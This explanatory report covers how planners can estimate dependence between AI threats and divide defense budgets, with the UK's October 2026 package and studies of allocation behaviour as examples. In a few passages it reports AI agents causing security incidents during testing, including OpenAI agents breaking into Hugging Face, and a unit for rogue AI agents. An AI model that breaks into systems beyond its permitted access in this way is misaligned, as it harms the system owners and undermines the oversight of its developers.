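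Some experts prefer to rate dependence in words rather than numbers. Werner and colleagues describe a technique for estimating human error in which an expert rates the dependence between two mistakes as zero, low, medium, high or complete. If the second mistake has a 10% chance on its own, the technique's formula raises that chance after a first mistake to 14.5% for low dependence, 23% for medium and 55% for high. The scale is easy to use, but someone had to choose the formula that converts each rating into a probability.

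Questions about medians also say little about tail dependence, so a planner worried about rare catastrophes should ask about extreme outcomes as well.

### Checking that the answers fit together

Each answer can be reasonable when the set is impossible. Suppose an expert says that the levels of threats A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do those of B and C. If each level has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then

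A = 0.9 × B + √0.19 × a

C = 0.9 × B + √0.19 × c

where a and c are the parts of A and C that are uncorrelated with B. The correlation between A and C is 0.81 + 0.19 × (the correlation between a and c). Since the correlation between a and c can't be lower than −1, the correlation between A and C can't be lower than 0.62. An expert who puts it at 0.3 has to revise at least one of her three answers.

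Moderate correlations restrict the third correlation much less. If A–B and B–C are both 0.5, A–C can be anything from −0.5 to 1. With more than three threats, the analyst has to test the whole table of correlations at once, because every group of three can be possible when the full table is not. The test is whether the table is "positive definite," which ensures that no weighted sum of the threats has a negative variance. Clemen and Reilly tried 81 variations of one table with four variables, and five were impossible.

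When an expert's answers produce an impossible table, it is better to show her the conflict than to have software replace the table with the nearest possible one. She may not agree with the adjusted numbers, and she will often know which answer she trusts least.

### How accurate are the answers?

Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six methods of asking people to estimate dependence in two experiments. Asking directly for the correlation gave the most accurate estimates. People also found it easier than the other methods, and their answers tended not to be mathematically inconsistent. According to Werner and colleagues, joint probabilities were the least accurate of the six, while conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and among the worst for consistency. Experience with the variables, training in the method, and averaging one person's answers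 from several methods all helped somewhat.

The errors can still be large. Clemen and Reilly used three methods to ask 58 business students about the monthly returns of three pairs of financial assets.

| Pair | Actual correlation | Average direct estimate | Average error of direct estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chrysler and an index of car companies | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
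| Chrysler and Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The students ranked the pairs correctly on average, but each estimate was off by about 0.25, whichever method they used. In the one-factor model with two threats that each have a 10% probability, an error of 0.25 in a correlation of 0.5 would change the joint probability from 3.2% to either 1.9% or 5.1%.

In these experiments, people who knew some statistics judged familiar pairs, such as height and weight or well-known stocks. Werner and colleagues found other studies concluding that direct estimates are unreliable, including one in which even trained statisticians had difficulty estimating correlations from graphs. Nobody can run the same test on AI catastrophes, and there is no reason to expect smaller errors in estimates about them.

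Practice also lags behind the research. Werner and colleagues found 53 case studies in which experts had judged dependence for a real decision or risk analysis. Conditional probabilities were popular despite their poor results in the experiments, partly because many models need them as inputs. About 37% of the case studies did not report how the experts' answers were combined.

### Weighting experts by test questions

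Roger Cooke, a co-author of that review, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value. She should think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the low value and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 18 of 20 true answers will fall between her low and high values. Her calibration score measures how well the results fit her stated probabilities, and her information score is higher when her ranges are narrow. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but she gets no weight if her calibration score falls below a cut-off.

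Skill at estimating individual quantities doesn't guarantee skill at estimating how they depend on each other. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested 14 graduate students and researchers on air pollution from power plants in Alabama. In one group of seven, Cooke's method gave all the weight to one person based on estimates of individual quantities. That person ranked last in the group at estimating correlations on one data set and second to last on the other.

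Morales-Nápoles and colleagues therefore scored dependence separately. Each person's score was 1 minus the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between their table of correlations and the true one. Weighting people by this score did better than weighting them equally in all four settings, with 0.95 against 0.66 in the best case and 0.76 against 0.74 in the closest.

That comparison is biased toward weighting because the cut-off was chosen to work best on the same answers used for scoring. In two of the settings, that cut-off gave all the weight to the best person. A fair test would use new questions. The participants had also received the pollution data a week earlier, so they were summarizing numbers they had already seen.

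AI analysts could write similar test questions about correlations between benchmark scores that developers have not yet published. Someone who answered them well would understand how AI abilities are correlated, but might know little about attackers or hospitals.

### Asking about causes

Experts may find it easier to describe how something could happen than to estimate a correlation. A fault tree begins with a failure and works backward to its causes. At an "or" branch, any one cause is enough, and at an "and" branch, all of them are necessary. If the same cause appears in two places, the tree shows how two failures are linked.

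For example, the hospital's intruder detection and the DNA company's screening might use the same AI model, which has a 2% chance of a fault that makes both fail. Each defense also has an 8% chance of failing for its own reasons. These chances are enough to calculate, without estimating a correlation, that each defense fails 9.8% of the time and both fail together 2.6% of the time (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08²). If their failures were independent, both would fail together 1.0% of the time.

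A Bayesian network is more flexible because a cause can raise or lower the probability of an effect without determining whether it happens. The network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Werner and colleagues found that Bayesian networks were the most common type of model in the case studies, at about 61%.

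Suppose a surge in AI capability has a 20% chance. As in the earlier example, each threat has a 30% chance if the surge happens and a 5% chance otherwise, so each has a 10% chance overall. If the surge is the only link between the threats, their joint probability is 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 2%. But the expert who gave a conditional probability of 30% implied a joint probability of 3%. The analyst can ask the expert whether that answer was too high or the network is missing a link, such as the theft of a model that helps with both attacks.

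Planners can also use the network to estimate how spending would change these probabilities. Halving the chance of a surge would lower the probability of each threat from 10% to 7.5% and the joint probability from 2% to 1.1%. Planners can't get this estimate from a correlation coefficient, because the same coefficient could come from a shared cause that no one can influence.

A network takes a lot of work to build. A threat with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and many of those combinations will be hard to imagine. The network will also leave out any cause that nobody thought of.

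### What experts have estimated for AI

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

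For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic," meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once assuming no additional measures against AI risks and again assuming "pragmatic" ones. The table gives average probabilities of catastrophic harm.

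| Risk | No additional measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without additional measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, including false or misleading information, at 12.8%. With pragmatic measures, the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI fell by 8 points, to 9%.

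Saeri and colleagues did not ask about joint probabilities, and they say the catastrophes are probably correlated. Their figures are therefore consistent with a wide range of total risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% if all the risks were independent, but could be as low as 21.5% if every other catastrophe happened only alongside the most likely one.

Some of the overlap comes from how the categories are defined. A pathogen designed with AI would count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous AI capabilities," so adding the two rows would count it twice. Cyberattacks and biological attacks also share a category, which makes it hard to use the survey to divide money between them.

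A planner also cannot read marginal returns from the table. The survey did not ask how well any particular defense works, and experts may have taken "pragmatic" to mean different policies. Risks with higher initial probabilities could also fall by more.

The probabilities may be too high as well. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

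Adding dependence to such a survey would take few extra questions if it covered few risks, since 24 risks form 276 pairs but the four threats form only six. Another method would be conditional forecasting, in which forecasters estimate the chance of each threat if some event happens, such as an AI model passing a particular test of biological skill by 2028, and again if it doesn't. Their answers would fill in the probability tables of a Bayesian network.

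Conditional forecasts work best when people can soon check whether the condition occurred, because only forecasts whose condition occurs can be scored. If forecasters make one set of forecasts in case a model passes a test and another in case it fails, and the model passes, nobody will learn whether the second set was any good. Forecasts conditional on a catastrophe can be scored only if the catastrophe happens.

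### When experts err together

A large survey can be much less informative than it looks if the experts have read the same reports. By the formula for portfolio variance, averaging 272 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would give a slightly less accurate estimate than averaging two independent experts. Clemen and Winkler showed that the value of adding another source can fall very quickly when the sources are positively dependent.

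It is less clear how dependent experts' judgments are. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined expert judgments collected at Delft University of Technology and found less dependence than expected, though they thought more sensitive measures could reveal more. Dependence may be stronger for AI risk than for most subjects, because there are few past events to learn from and many experts rely on the same company reports and test results.

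In the Delphi method, experts can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. This can help an expert who misunderstood a question correct herself, but it can also lead the whole group to adopt a persuasive mistake. An analyst should therefore keep the first-round answers, which the experts gave before seeing anyone else's. Recruiting virologists, network engineers and emergency planners would probably add more independent information than recruiting more AI specialists.

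Consulting more experts usually improves estimates of correlation. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging across people and averaging across methods both helped, with diminishing returns.

Averaging experts' estimates can also hide dependence between threats. Suppose one expert gives each of two threats an 18% chance, another gives each a 2% chance, and both consider the threats independent. The average for each threat is 10%, and multiplying the averages gives a joint probability of 1%. But if the experts are equally likely to be right, the joint probability is the average of 3.24% and 0.04%, or 1.64%. The experts disagree about something that affects both threats, perhaps how fast AI will improve, and that uncertainty makes the threats dependent. An analyst should therefore calculate each expert's joint probability before averaging.

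### Testing the decision at the limits

A poor estimate of dependence may be good enough if a better one wouldn't change the decision. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on Ord's book, describes a check that Ord recommends. The planner works out the best choice assuming the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, and sees whether the choice changes.

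Suppose threats A and B each have a 10% chance of occurring, and the same money can either eliminate A or buy defenses that each have an independent 55% chance of stopping their threat. The table shows the result for two cases, one where n catastrophes cause a loss of 100n² units and one where a single catastrophe would be terminal.

| Joint probability of A and B | Expected loss after eliminating A | Expected loss after stopping 55% of each | Chance of a terminal catastrophe after eliminating A | Chance of a terminal catastrophe after stopping 55% of each |
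|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | 10 | 9 | 10% | 9% |
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 9.4 | 10% | 8.8% |
| 10% (always together) | 10 | 13.1 | 10% | 7.0% |

If the catastrophes are terminal, the planner should spread the money in every row and needn't estimate the dependence. If they make each other worse, spreading is better in the first two rows and eliminating A is better in the last. The two choices are equally good at a joint probability of about 2.5%, so the planner only has to ask experts whether a cyberattack would raise the chance of a biological attack above 25%, which is easier than asking for an exact figure. At the 3% that the earlier expert implied, eliminating A is better by only 0.2 units, so the wrong choice would be only slightly worse.

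A planner can also test a narrower range around the best estimate of each correlation. Clemen and Reilly did this for an imaginary airline deciding whether to buy a plane. They varied four correlations by 0.25 in each direction, which was their students' typical error. In half of the possible combinations, the expected profit stayed within 7% of the original estimate.

With more than two threats, Ord's three cases can miss dependence that affects which threat to eliminate. In the earlier example of three 10% threats whose harms compound, eliminating A saves as much as eliminating C if all three are independent, if all three always happen together, or if no two ever happen together. A planner who tested only those cases would conclude that dependence doesn't affect the choice. But eliminating A saves more than eliminating C when only A and B are linked. With four threats, a planner should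 therefore also test cases in which only two or three are linked, starting with the pairs that experts can connect through a specific cause.

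## How do governments and people actually divide such budgets?

Few governments have announced spending on several AI threats in one package, but the United Kingdom did so in October 2026. It published how much each defense would receive and very little about why. (Numbers without a named source are again illustrations.)

### The British package of October 2026

The UK Treasury announced most of the package on October 24, four days before the annual Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists money for biosecurity, cyber defense and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models. The trade magazine Professional Security (2026) gives two further figures from the Budget: £154 million for cyber defense as a whole and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving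 rogue AI agents.

| Purpose | New money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | £165m | £100m for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| Cyber defense | £154m | £70m for a center that looks for weaknesses in infrastructure, £60m for a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents, and £24m not itemized |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
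| Rogue AI agents | £40m | The National Agentic Security Unit |
| Total | £479m | |

Reports of the cyber figure differ because they count different things. The Treasury's two cyber items total £130 million, the amount given in Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026), which mistakenly prints the pounds as euros. The £154 million probably includes both items, and some of the remaining £24 million may be for a new AI cyber security center in Manchester, for which the Treasury gave no figure. The £154 million can't also include the £40 million unit, because the three items together would cost £170 million. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry association techUK, gives a total of "£415m+", which adds up the Treasury's items but leaves out the new unit.

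A £25 million fund for cyber security companies is part of the £60 million for the Cyber Shield, so adding the two would count the same money twice. The Treasury also gave £60 million to a research procurement scheme that covers AI security and health care, but did not divide the sum between them.

Paul reports in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* that the government will contribute £100 million to the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic up to £200 million. The companies' share is mostly in kind. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access to its models and technical support. The lab can't pay a virologist with credits, and the government can't move the credits to cyber defense. A credit listed at £1 may cost the company much less than that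 to supply.

The lab and AISI both need access to American companies' models, so they are less independent than they might look as separate lines in a budget. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models, and that AISI has since resumed its tests. Another such restriction could delay AISI's testing and the lab's research at the same time.

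No item in the package is aimed specifically at manipulation. AISI could spend some of its money on it, since its researchers took part in the persuasion experiments described earlier, and the government may pay for work on deepfakes from other budgets. There is little evidence that labels or media education work, so it may be right to spend little on existing defenses against manipulation. That is also a reason to fund research into better defenses, but the package includes no money for it.

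### What the government gave as its reasons

The Treasury's main argument is that Britain will benefit economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats." Professional Security also quotes a line from the Budget: "The risks increase as AI becomes more capable and widely deployed." This describes a shared cause of the risks, but the government drew no conclusion from it about how to divide the money. In its published reasons, the government doesn't mention correlation, joint probabilities or how much harm each pound would prevent.

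Recent incidents probably influenced which threats received money. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments came under pressure after models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during testing. On October 12, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that several agencies would develop ways to contain such incidents, and the new unit received money about two weeks later. The serious flaws that AI models found in PHP, a widely used programming language, are less likely to have influenced the budget. Websites around the world shut down because of those flaws on October 22, two days before the Treasury's announcement, but ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) traces the Cyber Shield back to May.

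Responding to incidents makes sense when they reveal something new about a risk, as the summer's break-ins did. But a planner who relies on incidents will tend to neglect threats that haven't yet caused a disaster.

The government did publish one useful result for cyber defense. Narayan said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. This suggests that spending on such services can work, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the spending prevents. Without comparable figures for biosecurity and rogue agents, officials could not have used the result to equalize marginal returns.

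### New money and old money

The biological and cyber shares of the package are almost equal, at 34% and 32%. AISI gets 25% and the new unit 8%. But marginal returns depend on all the money a field receives, including the large commitments the government had already made.

| Area | Earlier commitment | New money | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | £1 billion | £165m | 17% |
| Cyber defense | £210m | £154m | 73% |
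| AI Security Institute | £240m | £120m | 50% |
| Rogue AI agents | No separate unit | £40m | New |

The first sum is for a *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, which the government announced in 2025. The second comes from a January 2026 plan to protect government departments and the wider public sector, described in Tech.eu's *UK bets £210M on cybersecurity to unlock digital government* (2026). The third is AISI's share of the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Biological threats get about 60% of the £1.93 billion in old and new money combined, and cyber defense gets about 19%.

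These totals are rough because they leave out other programs and may cover different numbers of years. The biosecurity centers will also deal with natural outbreaks and accidents, so only part of their cost goes toward defense against AI. Still, the comparison shows why we can't tell from the new money alone whether Britain spreads its budget too evenly.

Loss of control also had some funding already. AISI's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as intended and received £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That research is meant to stop AI systems from going rogue, whereas the £40 million unit will deal with those that already have.

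It is also unclear who compares the whole portfolio. AISI used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which closed in 2026. Three other departments took over its responsibilities. An official in charge of one program can find the best projects within it but has little reason to ask whether the money would do more good in another department.

### Two American comparisons

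In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to two areas, health and technical solutions for AI resilience. It did not say how it would divide the money between them. The second area could include defenses against all four threats, so the announcement shows even less than the British one about how the funder weighs those threats.

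Politics can require a government to spread part of a budget widely, as with grants from the US Department of Homeland Security. Congress guarantees every state at least 0.35% of the money in the two main programs, however small its risk. This commits 17.5% of the total to the fifty states before officials compare any threats. Officials distribute most of the rest according to estimated risk. A guaranteed minimum can win votes for a program and protect places whose risk officials have underestimated, but it can also divert money from places where it would do more good.

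### How people divide money among extinction risks

People without voters or departments to satisfy also tend to spread money evenly. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked participants to imagine running an organization with $100 million to spend on minimizing the chance that any of three independent disasters would happen. They recruited Americans online, of whom 2,072 passed an attention check and completed the study. Each made six decisions drawn from a set of 120.

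For each risk i, let sᵢ be the chance of surviving it without any spending, aᵢ the increase if it receives the whole budget, and vᵢ the share it actually receives. Returns do not diminish, so half the budget buys half the increase. Participants should then maximize

chance of surviving everything = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

A little more money for risk i raises this product in proportion to aᵢ/(sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ), which equals 1/(sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ). The best division therefore makes sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ the same for every risk that receives money. Elga and colleagues call sᵢ/aᵢ the "complacency" of a risk. It is low when humanity is unlikely to survive the risk or when money helps a lot, and the risks with the lowest complacency should get money first.

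Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving risk A, 40% for B and 60% for C. Spending the whole budget on one risk would raise the chance of surviving it by 20 percentage points for A, 40 for B or 30 for C, so their complacencies are 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Share of the budget for A, B and C | Chance of surviving A, B and C | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 10%, 40%, 60% | 2.4% |
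| 0%, 100%, 0% | 10%, 80%, 60% | 4.8% |
| One-third each | 17%, 53%, 70% | 6.2% |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 30%, 40%, 60% | 7.2% |
| 75%, 25%, 0% | 25%, 50%, 60% | 7.5% |

The best division raises A and B to 1.25 each and gives C nothing, because C starts at 2. Giving everything to B, where money buys the most percentage points, does less good than an even split.

Participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. Elga and colleagues measured evenness with entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get equal shares. The best divisions averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03, which correspond to equal splits among about 2.3 and 2.8 risks. The gap may be smaller for individuals, because the comparison appears to use the average division for each task. If one person gives everything to A and another gives everything to B, their average is an even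 split that neither chose.

People also paid too little attention to the chance of surviving each risk. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the answers, with one weight for the chance of survival and another for how much money helps. The best divisions required weights of 3.63 and 2.98, while the participants' weights were 0.97 and 2.39. Participants noticed where money would help most but largely overlooked that an extra percentage point of survival chance is worth more against a risk humanity will probably not survive.

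Explaining the problem in other ways had no clear effect. Elga and colleagues described spending to 797 participants as raising the chance of avoiding a disaster instead of lowering the chance of one. They gave another 492 the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival, which is almost the solution. Both groups made much the same mistakes as the first. The factor also seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

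### How much the experiment says about real budgets

One objection is that the risks in the experiment were far too high. In the example Elga posted online, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity less than a 0.1% chance of surviving them all. With small independent risks, as in the earlier example, the survival chance hardly affects the best division.

The objection applies to only one of the two mistakes. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving each of two risks, and the whole budget would add 5 percentage points to the first or 4 to the second. Spending everything on the first gives an 85.5% chance of surviving both, and an even split gives 85.1%. When risks are small and returns are constant, the best plan is usually to spend the whole budget where it adds the most percentage points. Splitting evenly is therefore still a mistake, though in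 this example it lowers the chance of survival by only 0.4 points.

Real defenses usually have diminishing returns, however, and Elga and colleagues acknowledge that constant returns are unrealistic. People who habitually spread their money may do well in ordinary life and go wrong only in problems like this one. The participants were also not officials, and their choices had no consequences.

Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers several complete allocations, each labeled with its effect on the total risk, instead of a list of projects with the risk each would reduce. A minister could then choose among full budgets without multiplying survival chances herself. They did not test this format, and they studied only independent risks. The format has a further advantage when threats are correlated or defenses share a weakness. In those cases, how much a project reduces the total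 risk depends on what else is funded, so it has to be judged as part of a complete allocation.

### When an even split is hard to beat

An even split looks better when the planner has to estimate the numbers the participants were given. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared an even split with 14 models for choosing investments, using seven datasets of monthly returns. Most of the models were refinements of Markowitz's method. None consistently beat the even split on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead of the portfolio, or the amount of trading required.

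The models failed because they require too many estimates. With 25 assets, Markowitz's method needs 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations. Some estimates will be badly wrong by chance, and the method puts the most money into the assets whose errors make them look best. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with figures typical of the American stock market, the method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split of 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

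Defense planners have far less data than investors, so they should be at least as wary of fine adjustments based on estimated correlations. Suppose two threats, A and B, have a combined expected loss of 40 units, each unit of money halves the loss from the threat it is spent on, and the planner has six units to spend. A weak estimate puts the expected loss from A at four times that from B. If the estimate is right, the planner should spend four units on A and two on B.

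| True expected loss from A and B | Loss left after spending 3 and 3 | Loss left after spending 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 and 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 and 20 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 8 and 32 | 5 | 8.5 |

Following the estimate gains one unit if it is right, but loses 1.25 if the threats are equal and 3.5 if the planner has them the wrong way round. Even if the planner never reverses them, the estimate has to be right more than 56% of the time to be worth following.

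The result for stocks doesn't justify an equal split across AI threats, though. DeMiguel and colleagues compared portfolios of stocks whose average returns were fairly similar, so an equal split could never be very wrong. Investors also pay less for stock in a company with poor prospects, which makes it a less bad purchase. Nothing similar lowers the price of a useless defense. If one defense prevents a hundred times as much harm per pound as another, even a rough estimate will usually show which is better, and ignoring it would allow a lot of avoidable harm. In the earlier simulation of six emerging technologies, where the defenses differed greatly, an equal split left about 55% more loss than the fitted allocation.

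Under an equal split, each threat's share also depends on how many threats the planner lists, and several defenses could get too little money to be effective. The evidence from investing is therefore more useful as a warning against precise optimization than as a rule for dividing the money.

### Comparing unlike threats

In 2010, the US National Research Council reviewed how the Department of Homeland Security analyzed risk. It found the department's methods good enough for natural disasters, which have long records, but not for terrorism. It concluded that no single measure could meaningfully combine the two kinds of risk, and advised the department not to attempt one risk assessment covering all its activities for the time being. It thought qualitative comparisons could still help.

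The AI threats differ in the same way. Historians can count past pandemics, but incidents with rogue AI agents are all recent and have mostly happened during tests. If an analyst gives each threat a 2% chance of catastrophe, the pandemic estimate might be wrong by a factor of two and the rogue AI estimate by a factor of a hundred. The two figures look equally reliable, and adding them together hides the difference.

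This warning conflicts with Elga and colleagues' advice to label each allocation with its effect on total risk, which requires such a sum. Officials could still present complete allocations without the total. For each one, they could show a minister the range of harm that might remain from each threat, with wide ranges where the evidence is thin. If one budget leaves less harm from every threat, it is better however the harms are compared. If one does better against pandemics and another against rogue agents, the minister has to decide how much weight to give an uncertain estimate, and should say publicly what she decided.

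## What does a calculation with correlated threats and defenses recommend?

A planner may face threats that rise together, defenses that fail together and catastrophes that make each other worse, all in the same budget. The example below includes all three. (Numbers without a named source are illustrations, as before.)

### Five packages compared

Suppose the world is calm 90% of the time and in a surge 10% of the time. Each of the four threats has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a calm period and a 55% chance in a surge, or 10% on average. The threats are independent within each state, so they are correlated only because they all face the same state. The chance that any two threats both cause catastrophes is then 3.25% (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²), which gives a correlation of 0.25, about the same as in the one-factor model with r = 0.5.

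The planner has four units of money and can leave them unspent or buy one of these packages:

- Four ideal defenses, at one unit each. Each always halves the chance of its threat.
- Four fragile defenses, at one unit each. Each halves the chance of its threat in calm periods but does nothing in a surge.
- Two robust defenses, at two units each. Each halves the chance of its threat even in a surge, but the other two threats get no defense.
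- Surge prevention, at four units. It halves the chance of a surge, from 10% to 5%.

Let n be the number of catastrophes. As before, the average of n, E[n], measures loss if losses add up, and the average of n², E[n²], stands for compounding loss. In a surge with no defense, for example, E[n] is 4 × 0.55 = 2.20. The earlier formula adds to this twice the joint probability of each of the six pairs, so E[n²] is 2.20 + 12 × 0.55² = 5.83. The last two columns of the table average E[n] and E[n²] across the states, weighting each state by its probability.

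| Package | Chance of a surge | E[n] when calm | E[n] in a surge | E[n²] when calm | E[n²] in a surge | E[n] overall | E[n²] overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 10% | 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.23 | 5.83 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Four ideal defenses | 10% | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.11 | 2.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Four fragile defenses | 10% | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 5.83 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Two robust defenses | 10% | 0.15 | 1.65 | 0.17 | 3.62 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
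| Surge prevention | 5% | 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.23 | 5.83 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Four ideal defenses are the best purchase, but the planner may not be able to tell them from fragile ones, because both kinds behave identically in calm periods, when most testing happens.

Without any defense, surges account for 55% of expected catastrophes (E[n]) and 74% of E[n²], although they occur only a tenth of the time. If the threats were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, E[n] would still be 0.40, but E[n²] would be 0.52 instead of 0.79.

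### Which assumption decides each comparison

The fragile defenses do badly because they fail during surges. They are useless 10% of the time. If each failed just as often but independently of the surge and of the others, E[n] would be 0.22 and E[n²] would be 0.34, not much worse than with ideal defenses. The covariance between threat and defense raises these figures to 0.31 and 0.68.

The choice between four fragile defenses and two robust ones depends on how losses combine. If losses add up, the two packages are almost equal, with E[n] at 0.31 and 0.30. If catastrophes make each other worse, the robust pair is better because it lowers E[n²] by 0.28, while the four fragile defenses lower it by only 0.11. In that case, a robust defense would be worth buying even if it cost all four units and left three threats undefended. E[n²] would then be 0.64, still below the 0.68 that four fragile defenses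 leave, although E[n] would be worse, at 0.35.

A planner will usually be unsure whether the four cheap defenses would hold in a surge. Suppose they would either all hold or all fail. Buying them is better than buying the robust pair if the chance of failure is below 91% when losses add up, or below about 56% when losses compound. So the planner only needs to judge whether failure in a surge is more likely than not.

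Surge prevention matches the robust pair only because it halves the chance of a surge. To match the four fragile defenses, it would have to cut that chance by 45% if losses add up, but by only about 20% if they compound. Surge prevention would achieve nothing if the threats had no common driver, so the case for it depends on the evidence that they have one.

The ranking changes again if any single catastrophe would be terminal. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 26.3% with no defense, 22.4% with surge prevention, 21.7% with two robust defenses and 18.3% with four fragile ones. In a surge, an undefended society has a 4% chance of escaping all four catastrophes, and two robust defenses raise that to 11%. Money does more good in calm periods, when society is likely enough to survive that improving its chances is worthwhile. This result would be weaker if the surge were less severe, but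 it shows that preparing for the worst period is not always a good strategy.

### Measures aimed at the common driver

Surge prevention has real-world counterparts, but no one has measured how much any of them changes the chance of a surge, so the figure of one half is an assumption.

Protecting model weights is the least disputed of these measures, because it stops thieves from gaining several dangerous abilities at once and doesn't slow anyone's research. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is gradually replacing outside software components with its own. This replacement may also remove some weaknesses that Anthropic shares with other companies. But weight security can't prevent a surge caused by a developer's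 own progress or by a model with public weights.

Staged access means giving a new model first to a small group, such as network defenders, and to everyone else later or never. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* recommends limiting broad access to high-risk abilities so that defenders have time to adapt. A company can do this without slowing its research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

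Staged access does little about loss of control inside the developer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so restrictions on customers would not have stopped them. If staged access halved the chance of a surge in the other three threats but left loss of control unchanged, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.325 instead of 0.30.

Pacing would act on the driver most directly, by slowing the growth of AI capability. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They said that companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone and did not yet have the means to slow down together.

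Anthropic's chief executive went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed embedding outside evaluators in every leading company, having companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and seeking cooperation with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

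By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals, which include risk assessments before companies train a model or use it internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model may help develop its successor. Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait of this kind, except for safety work. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though smaller experiments continued.

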